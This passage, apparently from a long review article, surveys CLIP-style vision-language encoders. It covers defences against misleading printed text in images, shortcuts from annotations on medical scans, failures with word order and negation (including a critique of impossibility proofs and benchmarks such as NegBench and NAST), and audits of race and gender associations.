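The search removed 8 of the 144 heads in the base-size model and between 24 and 29 in each of four larger ones. On ImageNet pictures with misleading words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, with the largest gain from 46.7% to 68.8%. On the ordinary ImageNet pictures, no model lost more than 0.7 points, though one lost 1.7 points on a test of aircraft types. Removing these heads also raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading notes, so the benefit isn't limited to the printed words used in the search. Even so, it recovered only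 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the printed words.

Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, which ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found. This beat Dyslexify on the altered ImageNet pictures for all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. They object that blurring requires extra computation for every image and reveals nothing about the model. Both points are fair, but a user who only wants fewer wrong answers should probably try blurring first.

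### Finding the heads without labels

The greedy search needs labelled pictures and many rounds of testing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaced it with a method that looks at what each head's output represents. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the attention steps in the last fifth of the network, with a separate dictionary of features for each head. For each feature they collected the N images that activate it most and computed a clarity score,

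$$\text{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_i\cdot x_j$$

which is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings x of those images. A feature for mallards collects pictures of mallards, which resemble one another. A feature for writing collects product labels, book covers and watermarks that have little else in common. In a ViT-B/16, two typical object features scored 0.70 and 0.72, and two writing features 0.23 and 0.27. The method selects heads whose average clarity is at least one standard deviation below the mean of their layer, and moves all of the class token's attention in those heads away from the picture.

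Across five encoders and three sets of photographs with misleading words, accuracy averaged 51.9% with no defence, 66.9% with Dyslexify and 74.4% with heads chosen by clarity. Choosing heads by clarity lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.0 point, compared with 0.3 for Dyslexify. Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify themselves for this comparison. Hufe and colleagues' published figures, from a search with more data, average 70.5% on the same three sets, so the real advantage over Dyslexify may be about half as large.

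To reduce the cost on ordinary images, Liu and colleagues added a gate that switches a head off only when it fires unusually strongly. The gate measures the size φ(x) of the head's contribution to the class token and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that size over images without text. It suppresses the head if

$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

The gate reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and from 3.3 to 0.4 points in the largest encoder. It also lowered accuracy on the attacked photographs from 74.4% to 71.0%, close to Dyslexify's published results. The gated version isn't fully label-free, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold θ by maximizing accuracy on attacked images with known labels.

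Their control experiments strengthen the case that specific heads are responsible. When they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen late heads, accuracy on attacked images rose by at most 7.9 points on average and fell for three of the five encoders, while ordinary accuracy dropped by 4 to 12 points. They also identified nearly the same heads with scrambled letters as with real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in a larger model. The heads evidently respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it means anything.

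The clarity score is less reliable when the images used for scoring all carry the same few words. CLIP gives these images similar embeddings, and writing features start to look like object features. With only five different words in the images, the correlation between a head's clarity ranking and its measured effect fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the ViT-B/16, and to zero in the larger model. Using DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, to compare the images avoided the problem. This weakness could matter for medical archives because X-rays often carry the same few markers.

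### Words on skin photographs and scans

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-lesion encoder built from OpenCLIP, by printing diagnostic labels on its test images. They repeated the greedy search on ISIC 2019, a collection of close-up lesion photographs, and then applied the defence to four test sets.

| Test set | No added text | Added text | Added text, with Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
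| ISIC 2019, benign or malignant | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k, eight diagnoses | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k, seven diagnoses | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The added text lowered the score on the melanoma set by 22 points, and the defence recovered 19.3 of them. Training on skin images had clearly not removed the encoder's ability to read text, which it had learned from web data. The defence worked less well on the two sets with many diagnoses, and on HAM10k it recovered less than a third of the loss. It had little effect on scores for images without added text, apart from an unexplained gain of 4.5 points on HAM10k.

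Accuracy doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms, so these figures don't show how many ill patients would have been sent home because of the text. They also describe the effect of a deliberate attack or a serious labelling mistake, since a skin photograph rarely has the wrong diagnosis printed on it.

Text that hospitals add for ordinary reasons is more common. Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, used medical and general models to study 780 breast ultrasound images, some of which had notes on them. In a two-dimensional plot of the image embeddings, images marked "BREAST" and images marked "AXILLA" (the armpit) formed separate clusters. Words such as "left" and "right" did not separate the images this way. Images with lines drawn to mark a tumour formed another cluster. PubMedCLIP also groups X-rays partly by their annotations.

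Takeda and Sakai then trained a linear classifier to diagnose tumours from the embeddings. They hid random parts of each image thousands of times to see which parts affected the output, and in their example the resulting heat map was strongest over the printed words. Relying on those words would be the same kind of shortcut as relying on the chest drain. If doctors scan the armpit mainly when they suspect a cancer has spread, the word "axilla" predicts disease without any information from the tissue.

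It is unclear whether medical training protects models from being misled by text in images. The abstract of Takeda and Sakai's paper calls non-medical models "particularly vulnerable" to such text, but the results section reports no significant difference between medical and non-medical models. That section presents plots and heat maps but doesn't measure how many diagnoses change when the text does. WhyLesionCLIP's 22-point loss is better evidence, and it suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on medical training for protection.

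### Other routes for the text, and tasks that need it

Dyslexify's success with CLIP doesn't carry over straightforwardly to many generative vision-language models. It protects only the class token, but these models use the vectors for individual patches, which still encode the text. Liu and colleagues tried switching off reading heads at every position in the encoders of three such model families. A Gemma 3 model gained about one point on questions about images with misleading text, and the InternVL3.5 models gained nothing significant. Removing random heads from the Gemma model worked about as well on all but the hardest questions.

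Neither group tested the defences against attackers who know about them. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible, because typographic attacks offer no gradient to follow. But an attacker can use trial and error, which needs no gradient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that writing that looks different enough from ordinary text might get past the heads they selected. The reported gains are best read as protection against accidents and unsophisticated attacks.

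Some tasks also depend on reading. On a test of recognising words in photographs, Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of words to choose from. One large model fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this loss for their method. In hospitals, radiographers put an "L" or "R" on X-rays to mark the patient's side, and an encoder that can't read the marker may have trouble detecting that an image has been flipped.

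## Word order, attributes and negation in text queries

An encoder can also treat a text query as what researchers call a bag of words, where the embedding records which words occur but very little about how they relate. For example, "a small nodule and a large effusion" and "a large nodule and a small effusion" describe different patients, but an encoder may give both nearly the same score for any X-ray (an effusion is a build-up of fluid, here around the lungs). It may also give "no pneumonia" a high score for an X-ray that shows pneumonia.

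The contrastive loss does little to teach an encoder how the words in a caption relate to each other, because a list of the words is nearly always enough to find the right caption. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a batch from the web almost never contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass".

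### Tests with the same words in a different order

Winoground (2022) pairs two pictures with two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP matched both pictures and captions correctly on 8% of the items, compared with 17% for guessing. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), also from 2022, is much larger, and its false captions follow rules, such as swapping two adjectives. Many of these captions sounded odd, so a model could reject them without using the picture. SugarCrepe (2023) uses fluent false captions instead.

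*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests several encoders on ARO's attribute questions and on newer benchmarks. CLEVR-bind uses pictures of simple coloured shapes. If a picture shows a purple cube and a yellow sphere, for example, the encoder has to reject "purple sphere". WhatsUp tests whether an encoder can identify where objects are. NegCLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned on captions with swapped words.

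| Encoder | CLEVR-bind | ARO, attributes | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 22.2% | 61.3% | 31.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 20.2% | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| NegCLIP | 21.8% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| SigLIP | 13.3% | 48.4% | 26.0% |

Written words in images affected SigLIP less than CLIP, but SigLIP does worse than CLIP here. NegCLIP's lead on ARO mostly disappears on the other two tests, so it probably learned to handle mainly the kind of swap it was trained on. In SugarCrepe's hardest category, which swaps two objects in a sentence, CLIP's ViT-B/16 model scores 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

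Word order has some effect on the embedding, but often the wrong one. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (2025) found that CLIP's text encoder gives the most weight to the object mentioned first, while the image encoder favours the largest object. "A nodule and an effusion" and "an effusion and a nodule" mean the same thing, but searching an archive with each can return images in a different order. Lavoie and colleagues found a similar preference for the first sentence of a long caption.

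### An impossibility proof

Kang and colleagues argue that better training cannot fully solve these problems, because the fault lies in comparing one image vector with one text vector. They set four conditions for an ideal encoder:

- Content: a picture of a car and a ball scores higher with "car" or "ball" than with any absent object, and two pictures of the same object stay closer than pictures of different objects.
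- Attribute binding: a red car beside a black ball gets a different embedding from a black car beside a red ball.
- Spatial relations: moving the objects changes the embedding, and pictures that share a position or relation are closer than pictures that don't.
- Negation: "not a chair" scores lower with a chair than other texts do. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin", which are both true of most pictures, are more alike than "chair" and "penguin".

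According to the abstract, no embedding space can satisfy any two of these four conditions at once. The narrower claim in the body of the paper is that the content condition conflicts with each of the other three.

For attribute binding, the argument starts with the best place for a picture of two objects. Write i(x) for the embedding of a representative picture of object x. The vector u for a picture of x and y should be close to i(x) and i(y) and far from every other object z, so Kang and colleagues choose the u of length one that maximises

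$$u\cdot i(x)+u\cdot i(y)-\sum_{z\neq x,y}u\cdot i(z)=u\cdot\Big(2i(x)+2i(y)-\sum_{\text{all }z}i(z)\Big)$$

If the vectors of all objects sum to about zero, the last term vanishes and the best u points along i(x) + i(y). The picture of two objects is then a superposition, or blend, of the two single-object pictures.

Next comes the attribute. A red car must stay close to a car but move towards the word "red". With t(a) for the embedding of attribute a, and δ and p for small numbers, the proof sets

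$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

If "red" is equally close to cars and balls, p is the same for both, and "black" likewise has a single weight q. Blending x with attribute a and y with attribute b then gives a vector in the direction of

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

Nothing in this sum depends on which object has which attribute, so swapping the attributes leaves it unchanged.

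In a small example, each vector has four coordinates, for car, ball, red and black. A red car is (0.90, 0, 0.44, 0) and a black ball is (0, 0.90, 0, 0.44), which add up to (0.90, 0.90, 0.44, 0.44). A black car and a red ball add up to the same vector.

### How far the proof holds

Using one representative picture per object is a harmless simplification, because a space that fails with one picture per object will also fail with thousands.

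The premise that object vectors sum to zero is doubtful, since Kang and colleagues themselves cite work showing that CLIP's embeddings are far from evenly spread. But the binding argument holds without this premise, because any nonzero sum is the same for both pairings.

The formula for attributes is a bigger problem. It assumes that redness shifts a car and a ball in exactly the same way, which Kang and colleagues call a "strong assumption". They added random noise to the formula and found that the two pairings still had a cosine of about 1. But their condition only requires a cosine below 1, so a small difference is enough. Suppose the example has a fifth coordinate, set to 0.3 for the red car with the black ball and to −0.3 for the swapped pair. The cosine between the two pictures falls to 0.91. If each caption gets the same vector as its picture, the right caption scores 1.00 and the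 wrong one 0.91. "Car" and "ball" still score higher than any absent object.

The proof excludes this solution because it requires the single best position for content, although the content condition is only that present objects outscore absent ones. It therefore shows that an encoder optimised purely for content in this way would lose attribute binding, but it leaves open whether another encoder could do both. Storing such differences for thousands of objects and attributes in a few hundred coordinates may still be hard, and the test results suggest that current training does little to encourage it.

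The negation argument depends on the premise that the object vectors sum to zero. Under that premise, the best vector for "not a chair" is the opposite of "chair", so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are exactly as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", which violates the negation condition. If 100 objects each have their own coordinate instead, their vectors don't sum to zero, and the same optimisation gives "not a chair" the value −0.1 in the chair coordinate and 0.1 in the other 99. This vector scores −0.1 with a chair, 0.1 with a penguin and 0.96 with "not a penguin", which satisfies every part of the condition. However, the margin is narrow, since "penguin" scores 1.0 with a penguin, and it shrinks as the number of objects grows.

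The spatial proof compares three pictures. The first shares a position with the second and a relation with the third, so it should be similar to both. But in the optimal placement, making one pair more similar makes the other less similar. The proof again depends on requiring the placement to be optimal.

An earlier proof, in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023), uses an even stricter condition, that the cosine must be exactly 1 for every true description of an image and exactly −1 for every false one. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a cat picture and a dog picture, so the embeddings of both pictures must point in the same direction as that text, and therefore as each other. But "a dog" is true of only the dog picture, so it would have to score both 1 and −1 with the cat picture. The logic is sound, but real encoders work by ranking scores, which doesn't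 require these exact values. Brody leaves looser thresholds to future work.

### NegBench

The most widely used test of negation is NegBench, which Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos, synthetic images and chest X-rays. For each photograph, the researchers picked one object that was present and one that was absent but often appears in such scenes, then had a language model write natural-sounding captions about both.

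In the retrieval task, the encoder searches for the picture that matches a query, such as a kitchen scene with "no fork". On COCO, CLIP ranked the right picture in its top five 6.8 percentage points less often when the query included a negated part. On synthetic pictures made in pairs that differ by one object, the drop was 23.0 points for NegCLIP and 18.0 for ConCLIP, a model fine-tuned specifically for negation.

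The multiple-choice task offers four descriptions of one picture. In one example, the picture shows a motorbike and no person. The right answer is "There is no person in this image", and a wrong one is "This image does not feature a motorbike." An encoder that disregards "no" and "not" will choose the motorbike sentence, since it names what is in the picture. This explains how CLIP could score 82% on questions with an affirmative answer and only 3% on those with a negated answer, far below the 25% expected from guessing. (These figures are for VOC2007, a set of everyday photographs.)

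CLIP's ViT-B/32 model scored 39.2% on COCO across all question types, and Kang and colleagues report the same figure. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from larger CLIP models, SigLIP or the newer AIMV2. However, an appendix table in their paper gives quite different totals, including 16.3% for the same CLIP model, and ranks the largest encoder first on both sets of photographs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its finding about size is less secure than its finding about negation.

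SigLIP 2 also does worse when a query contains negation. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) reports that it ranks the right COCO picture first for 43.4% of ordinary queries and 32.0% of negated ones. CLIP is less accurate on both but drops less, from 29.8% to 25.0%.

The generative model LLaVA did much better than CLIP on the multiple-choice questions, although it uses a CLIP image encoder. This suggests that much of the problem lies in CLIP's text encoder or its use of a single similarity score. Generative models also make negation errors, including in medicine.

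### Training on negated captions

The obvious remedy is to train the encoder on more negated text. Alhamoud and colleagues added negated captions to about ten million web pictures, using an object detector to check that the negated objects were absent. They also made sets of one true and three false captions and trained the encoder to choose the true one. The table gives results on COCO for CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. Retrieval is measured by how often the right picture was in the top five.

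| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary queries | Negated queries | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Web pictures with their original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Same pictures with negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice sets | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on negated captions raised retrieval on negated queries by 9.8 points, but fine-tuning on the original captions already gave 6.5 of those points. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice sets gave the best multiple-choice result but lost most of the retrieval gain. These sets closely resemble the test questions, so some of their benefit may come from familiarity with the format.

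Sammani and colleagues also question the retrieval scores, because NegBench counts only one picture per query as correct, although many pictures may show a kitchen with no person in it. They had a generative model check whether each retrieved picture matched the rest of the query and then whether the excluded object was absent. CLIP's first result passed both checks for 40.3% of queries, compared with 43.8% for the model fine-tuned on negated captions and 53.1% for NegCLIP.

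Little of NegCLIP's lead comes from handling negation better. When the first result matched the rest of the query, it lacked the excluded object 85% of the time for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for the model trained on negated captions. These rates are high because most pictures lack any given object. Training on negated captions helped more on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries that Sammani and colleagues wrote to isolate negation, where it raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 53.1%.

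Others have changed the training method. *HANCLIP* (2026) trains encoders in a curved, hyperbolic space. With HANCLIP, the large SmartCLIP encoder ranked the right picture first for 46.29% of NegBench queries, up from 43.75%. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) uses separate training objectives for denying something that is in the picture and something that isn't, and fine-tunes only the front layers of the text encoder.

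### "No pleural effusion"

The contrastive loss makes negation harder to learn, even from radiology reports, which often list what a patient doesn't have. Kang and colleagues note that "an image without a turtle" is a fair training caption only if every other picture in the batch contains a turtle. When a chest X-ray report rules out a finding, other X-rays in the batch often lack it too, which produces the false mismatches described earlier.

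In the medical part of NegBench, encoders choose between a statement that an X-ray shows lung opacity and one that it does not. In a control task, they choose between lung opacity and a different finding. Accuracy was lower on the negation task than on the control by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. CONCH was trained on microscope images of tissue, so its result on X-rays is weak evidence of how it performs in its intended use.

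In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) studied a single finding, pleural effusion. They searched 70 chest X-rays, half of which showed an effusion, using 99 prompts that affirmed or denied one. The encoder often returned images with an effusion when the prompt excluded it. Fine-tuning on 230 images improved retrieval for negated prompts by about 10%, and by nearly 15% when each example was paired with an opposite image and prompt. Both fine-tuned versions did slightly worse on positive prompts.

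This is weak evidence about medical encoders because the test set is tiny and it isn't clear which encoder was tested. The paper calls it CheXagent, a model for reading chest X-rays, but the checkpoint it names appears to be a general OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) ran a much larger test, with 6,965 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They wrote each question in two versions, one with a negation such as "no cardiomegaly" (no enlarged heart) and one with a positive phrase such as "normal heart size". Two radiologists reviewed the positive phrases, though some are looser than others, such as "aerated alveoli" for "no pneumonia". All seven medical encoders tested, including BiomedCLIP, MedCLIP and PubMedCLIP, did worse on the negated version. For the original CLIP, the gap was 15.4 points.

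A bag-of-words encoder would produce such a gap, because all four answers in the negated version name the same three conditions and differ mainly in which ones they deny, while the answers in the other version contain different words. Rephrasing a query positively may therefore help a user whose encoder can't be retrained.

### Training the layers that process negation

NAST, short for Negation-Aware Selective Training, concentrates fine-tuning on the layers that respond most to negation. To find them, Abbasi and colleagues took pairs of captions such as "There is no edema" and "There is severe edema", where one was true of the X-ray. They ran the true caption through the text encoder but replaced one internal vector, at layer ℓ and word position p, with the corresponding vector from the false caption. With S for the similarity score, the causal tracing effect is

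$$\text{CTE}(\ell,p)=\frac{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{replaced}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{false}}}$$

If the true caption scores 0.28, the false one 0.24 and the altered run 0.25, the effect is 0.03/0.04, so that one vector would account for 75% of the difference between the captions' scores. The largest effects were in the first four layers, which fits the choice of front layers in *Omni-NegCLIP*. NAST averages the effects for each layer, rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies each layer's training updates by the square root of the result.

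The training data consist of nearly a million pairs of X-rays and statements. The false statements change one detail, such as left to right, small to large, or present to absent. When CLIP had to choose the true statement from a set of typically five to seven, its accuracy was 24.6% before NAST and 55.6% after it. The model that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on everyday negated captions reached 48.7%.

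Most of that seven-point lead comes from the medical data. When Abbasi and colleagues trained both methods on the same X-ray statements, NAST led by only 54.3% to 52.1%. The gains were also smaller for encoders with earlier medical training, such as BiomedCLIP, which rose from 46.5% to 52.7%.

NAST reduced the gap between negated and positive wording from 15.4 to 2.8 points, and accuracy on statements without negation also improved. On a separate set of X-rays with expert labels, accuracy in choosing between "There is" and "There is no" rose from 58.3% to 63.7%, but an encoder that is still wrong about a third of the time can't be trusted to rule out a disease.

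### Scoring patch by patch and word by word

Kang and colleagues propose changing the score instead of the encoder. They compute the cosine between every image patch and every word. For a ViT-B/16 model, this gives a grid with 30 rows, one per word or piece of a word, and 197 columns, one per patch plus one for the class token. For words such as "above" and "not", they replace the cosines with a fixed row of random numbers that makes each word recognisable. A small network then turns the grid into a single score.

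Training this network on COCO raised accuracy on CLEVR-bind from 20.2% to 39.9% and on WhatsUp from 30.5% to 63.7%. The gain on NegBench's COCO questions was smaller, from 41.5% to 48.6%. A similar network that received only the two final embeddings stayed at chance on WhatsUp, which suggests that the patches and words contain information that the final embeddings lose. But this second network may have failed to learn because it had so little training data.

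The method reduced accuracy at naming flowers from 67.7% to 43.7%, and a similar loss would matter when classifying skin lesions or tissue types that differ only subtly. A hospital would also have to store 197 vectors per image instead of one and run the network on every image for every new query.

### Negation as a region or a direction

SpaceVLM keeps a single vector per image and changes only the query. A language model splits a query such as "a dog but not on grass" into "a dog" and "grass", and the text encoder embeds each part. The method then defines a region of the embedding space that is close to the first embedding and outside a set distance from the second. It scores images by their similarity to the direction at the centre of that region. Queries without negation are unaffected.

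With this method, SigLIP 2 ranks the right COCO picture first for 43.3% of negated queries, up from 32.0% and almost equal to its 43.4% on ordinary queries. But the negated queries are ordinary captions with a negated phrase added, so deleting that phrase should give about the same result. The retrieval scores therefore can't show whether the method excludes pictures that contain the negated concept. *Not Just What's There* (2026) takes a related approach, lowering a picture's score if it matches the negated concept.

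Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues justify using regions with a proof sketch that no single vector can separate cats from everything else by a fixed margin. They overlook negative scores. A vector pointing away from "cat" might give every cat a score below −0.5 and everything else a score above −0.2, a margin of more than 0.3. Regions may still be useful, but the argument doesn't show that they are necessary.

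To look for a negation direction inside the text encoder, Sammani and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish 4,000 COCO captions from negated versions. The probe reached at least 99% accuracy at the fourth layer in three CLIP models. This shows that the encoder contains information about negation, but a probe could succeed by detecting the word "no" without any information about what it applies to.

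They then used the probe's direction w, scaled to length one, to change the vector h at the end of the text in every layer:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

The number α sets the strength of the change. On SimpleNeg, steering raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 54.3%, slightly above the 53.1% of the model fine-tuned on negated captions. With two smaller judge models, the fine-tuned model scored one to two points higher. Steering needs far less data than fine-tuning, only a few thousand sentences and no images, but it uses the same w whatever the query excludes.

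Brody suggests the simpler option of having the encoder score each basic category separately and combining the scores outside the encoder. To find X-rays with an effusion but no collapsed lung, a hospital could search for "pleural effusion" and remove images that score highly for "collapsed lung", so the encoder never has to process the word "no". Someone still has to choose the cut-off for removal, which requires labelled images. If the "collapsed lung" score depends on chest drains, the search would remove the wrong images.

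## Associations with race, gender and occupation

An image search can return mostly women even when the query doesn't mention gender. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, used four encoders to search a collection of face photographs for "Photo of a nurse". On average, 96 of the top 100 faces were women's. If most training pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a woman's face is a useful cue for the word, just as a meadow is a useful cue for "a cow".

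### Measuring an association

One common test gives the encoder face photographs and a list of labels, and counts how often each group of people gets each label. Another runs a neutral query and looks at who appears in the top k results. The usual measure for this is

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a\,\log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

where f_a is group a's share of the top k results and f'_a is the share it would have without any skew. Suppose 80 of the top 100 results are women, and half of the people in the collection are women. The ratio is 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men, so the skew is log 1.6, or 0.47.

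*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) sets f'_a to the group's share of the whole collection, while *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) sets it to an equal share for every group. If women made up 80% of the collection, the skew in the example would be 0 by the first method and still 0.47 by the second.

The maximum skew is log 2 (0.69) for two groups and log 7 (1.95) for seven when the groups' reference shares are equal, so figures for gender and race aren't directly comparable. Skew is also rarely zero, since even a random draw of 100 people from an evenly mixed collection gives about 0.08 on average.

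Association tests use the similarity scores themselves instead of a ranking. With F for a set of images of women, M for a set of images of men and c for the embedding of a word, the association is

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

If "nurse" scores 0.24 on average with the images of women and 0.22 with the images of men, and the standard deviation over all the images is 0.02, the association is 1.

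Measured bias can depend on the choice of photographs. Ramos and colleagues compared how well 29 CLIP models found the captions of photographs of men and women. The model with the fourth-smallest gender gap overall had the largest gap on photographs with guitars. Clothing and background also differ between groups in real photographs, so a skew may come from these differences rather than from the face. To separate these causes, Chen, Huang and colleagues edit only the facial features related to race and gender and keep the rest of the picture fixed (*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, 2026).

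### OpenAI's face tests and early audits

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI tested CLIP's ViT-L/14 model on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. The model chose among 21 labels for each photograph. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender, and the other seven were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan".

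| Group in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces almost twice as often as to those of any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men's faces and 9.8% of women's. White and Indian faces received these crime-related labels most often, which doesn't fit the usual stereotype.

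The high rate for White faces may partly come from the competing labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) cites Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan's 2022 work for the observation that White people are the default in web data. If captions rarely mention that someone is White, a label naming this race will match White faces only weakly, and "criminal" can more easily score highest. OpenAI's test can't confirm this because it records only the highest-scoring label.

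The list of labels clearly affected the results by age. CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19, but to only 14.7% when the researchers added the label "child". As with the apple and the iPod, the original list had no good description of the picture, so CLIP chose a bad one. Anyone can write a list of labels for CLIP, and it doesn't warn developers who forget to include "child".

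Agarwal and colleagues also ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress with 300 occupations as labels. When they counted only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top ones for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a different list of labels, taken from commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women. Many of these associations would affect the results of a system that uses every label above a low threshold but would be hidden in one that shows only its top label.

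Other early studies found associations with nationality and occupation. According to Ramos and colleagues, *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found that CLIP associated images of Asian people with alienating words. Ramos and colleagues also describe an example from a 2021 audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in which CLIP matched a picture of a female astronaut more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". This single example does not establish how often such mismatches happen.

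*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested four versions of CLIP more systematically, using a list of about 400 words in nine categories, and found stereotypes about gender and race in all four. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a search for "terrorist" returned a disproportionate number of Middle Eastern men.

### The people in the training pictures

CLIP's training data isn't public, so researchers who want to trace associations to their source mostly study LAION's datasets. Birhane and colleagues compared the image descriptions in two of them and found more hateful content in LAION-2B than in the smaller LAION-400M (*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, 2023).

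Girrbach and colleagues also ran a person detector on all the images they could still download from LAION-400M, and trained classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people. About 42% of these people looked male and 35% female, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% looked White, four times the share of the next largest group, but for more than half of the people the classifier couldn't assign a race. Its race labels agreed only moderately well with those of human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

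They then looked at captions that contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of the pictures with these captions was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. The share was 51% higher for people who looked Black, 206% higher (about three times as high) for people who looked Middle Eastern, and 22% lower for people who looked White. The person in such a picture could be a victim, a judge or an actor, but an encoder that treats the caption as a bag of words can still learn to associate the person's race or gender with crime.

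To test how closely the model follows its training data, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women among the pictures captioned with it to d(c) in a CLIP model trained on the same data. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in d(c), depending on the test photographs, and was best with photographs from LAION-400M itself.

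This is good evidence that the encoder's gender associations follow those in its data. It doesn't show whether training amplifies them, because the line can have any slope, so a model that doubled every association would fit just as well. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the tested words with people who weren't white.

### Thirty-three health professions

Siddiqui and colleagues tested 33 roles, from surgeon to hospital cleaner. For each role, they searched the 108,501 photographs in FairFace for "Photo of a [role]" and recorded the gender, race and age labels of the top 100 faces. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 models and OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, both trained on LAION-2B. The table gives averages over the four encoders for some of the roles.

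| Role | Men | Largest racial group |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4% | Latino, 24% |
| Midwife | 6% | Black, 39% |
| Speech therapist | 21% | White, 30% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | Indian, 21% |
| Surgeon | 68% | Indian, 33% |
| Cardiologist | 82% | Indian, 34% |
| Psychiatrist | 86% | White, 28% |
| Ambulance driver | 91% | Indian, 31% |

The encoders agreed on nurses and ambulance drivers but differed on many other roles, so an audit of one encoder is a poor guide to another. The share of men among dermatologists was 78% and 81% in two of the encoders and 24% and 13% in the other two, which averages to about half. Indian faces were the largest group for 28 of the 33 roles in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 but for only 9 in its ViT-H/14, although both models were trained on the same data.

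The audit is less convincing on age, which it reports as the strongest bias. Siddiqui and colleagues compared the results with an even split between people under 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or over. FairFace is balanced by race but not by age, so a random sample wouldn't match that split. An encoder also isn't making a mistake when it returns few children for "surgeon".

A close-up of a face rarely shows what someone does for a living, so an encoder used to search face photographs for an occupation has little to rank by except appearance. The audit therefore measures how the encoder ranks photographs when they contain no better evidence. In an ordinary photo archive, uniforms and equipment would also affect the ranking and might reduce the skew.

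### Larger models and larger datasets

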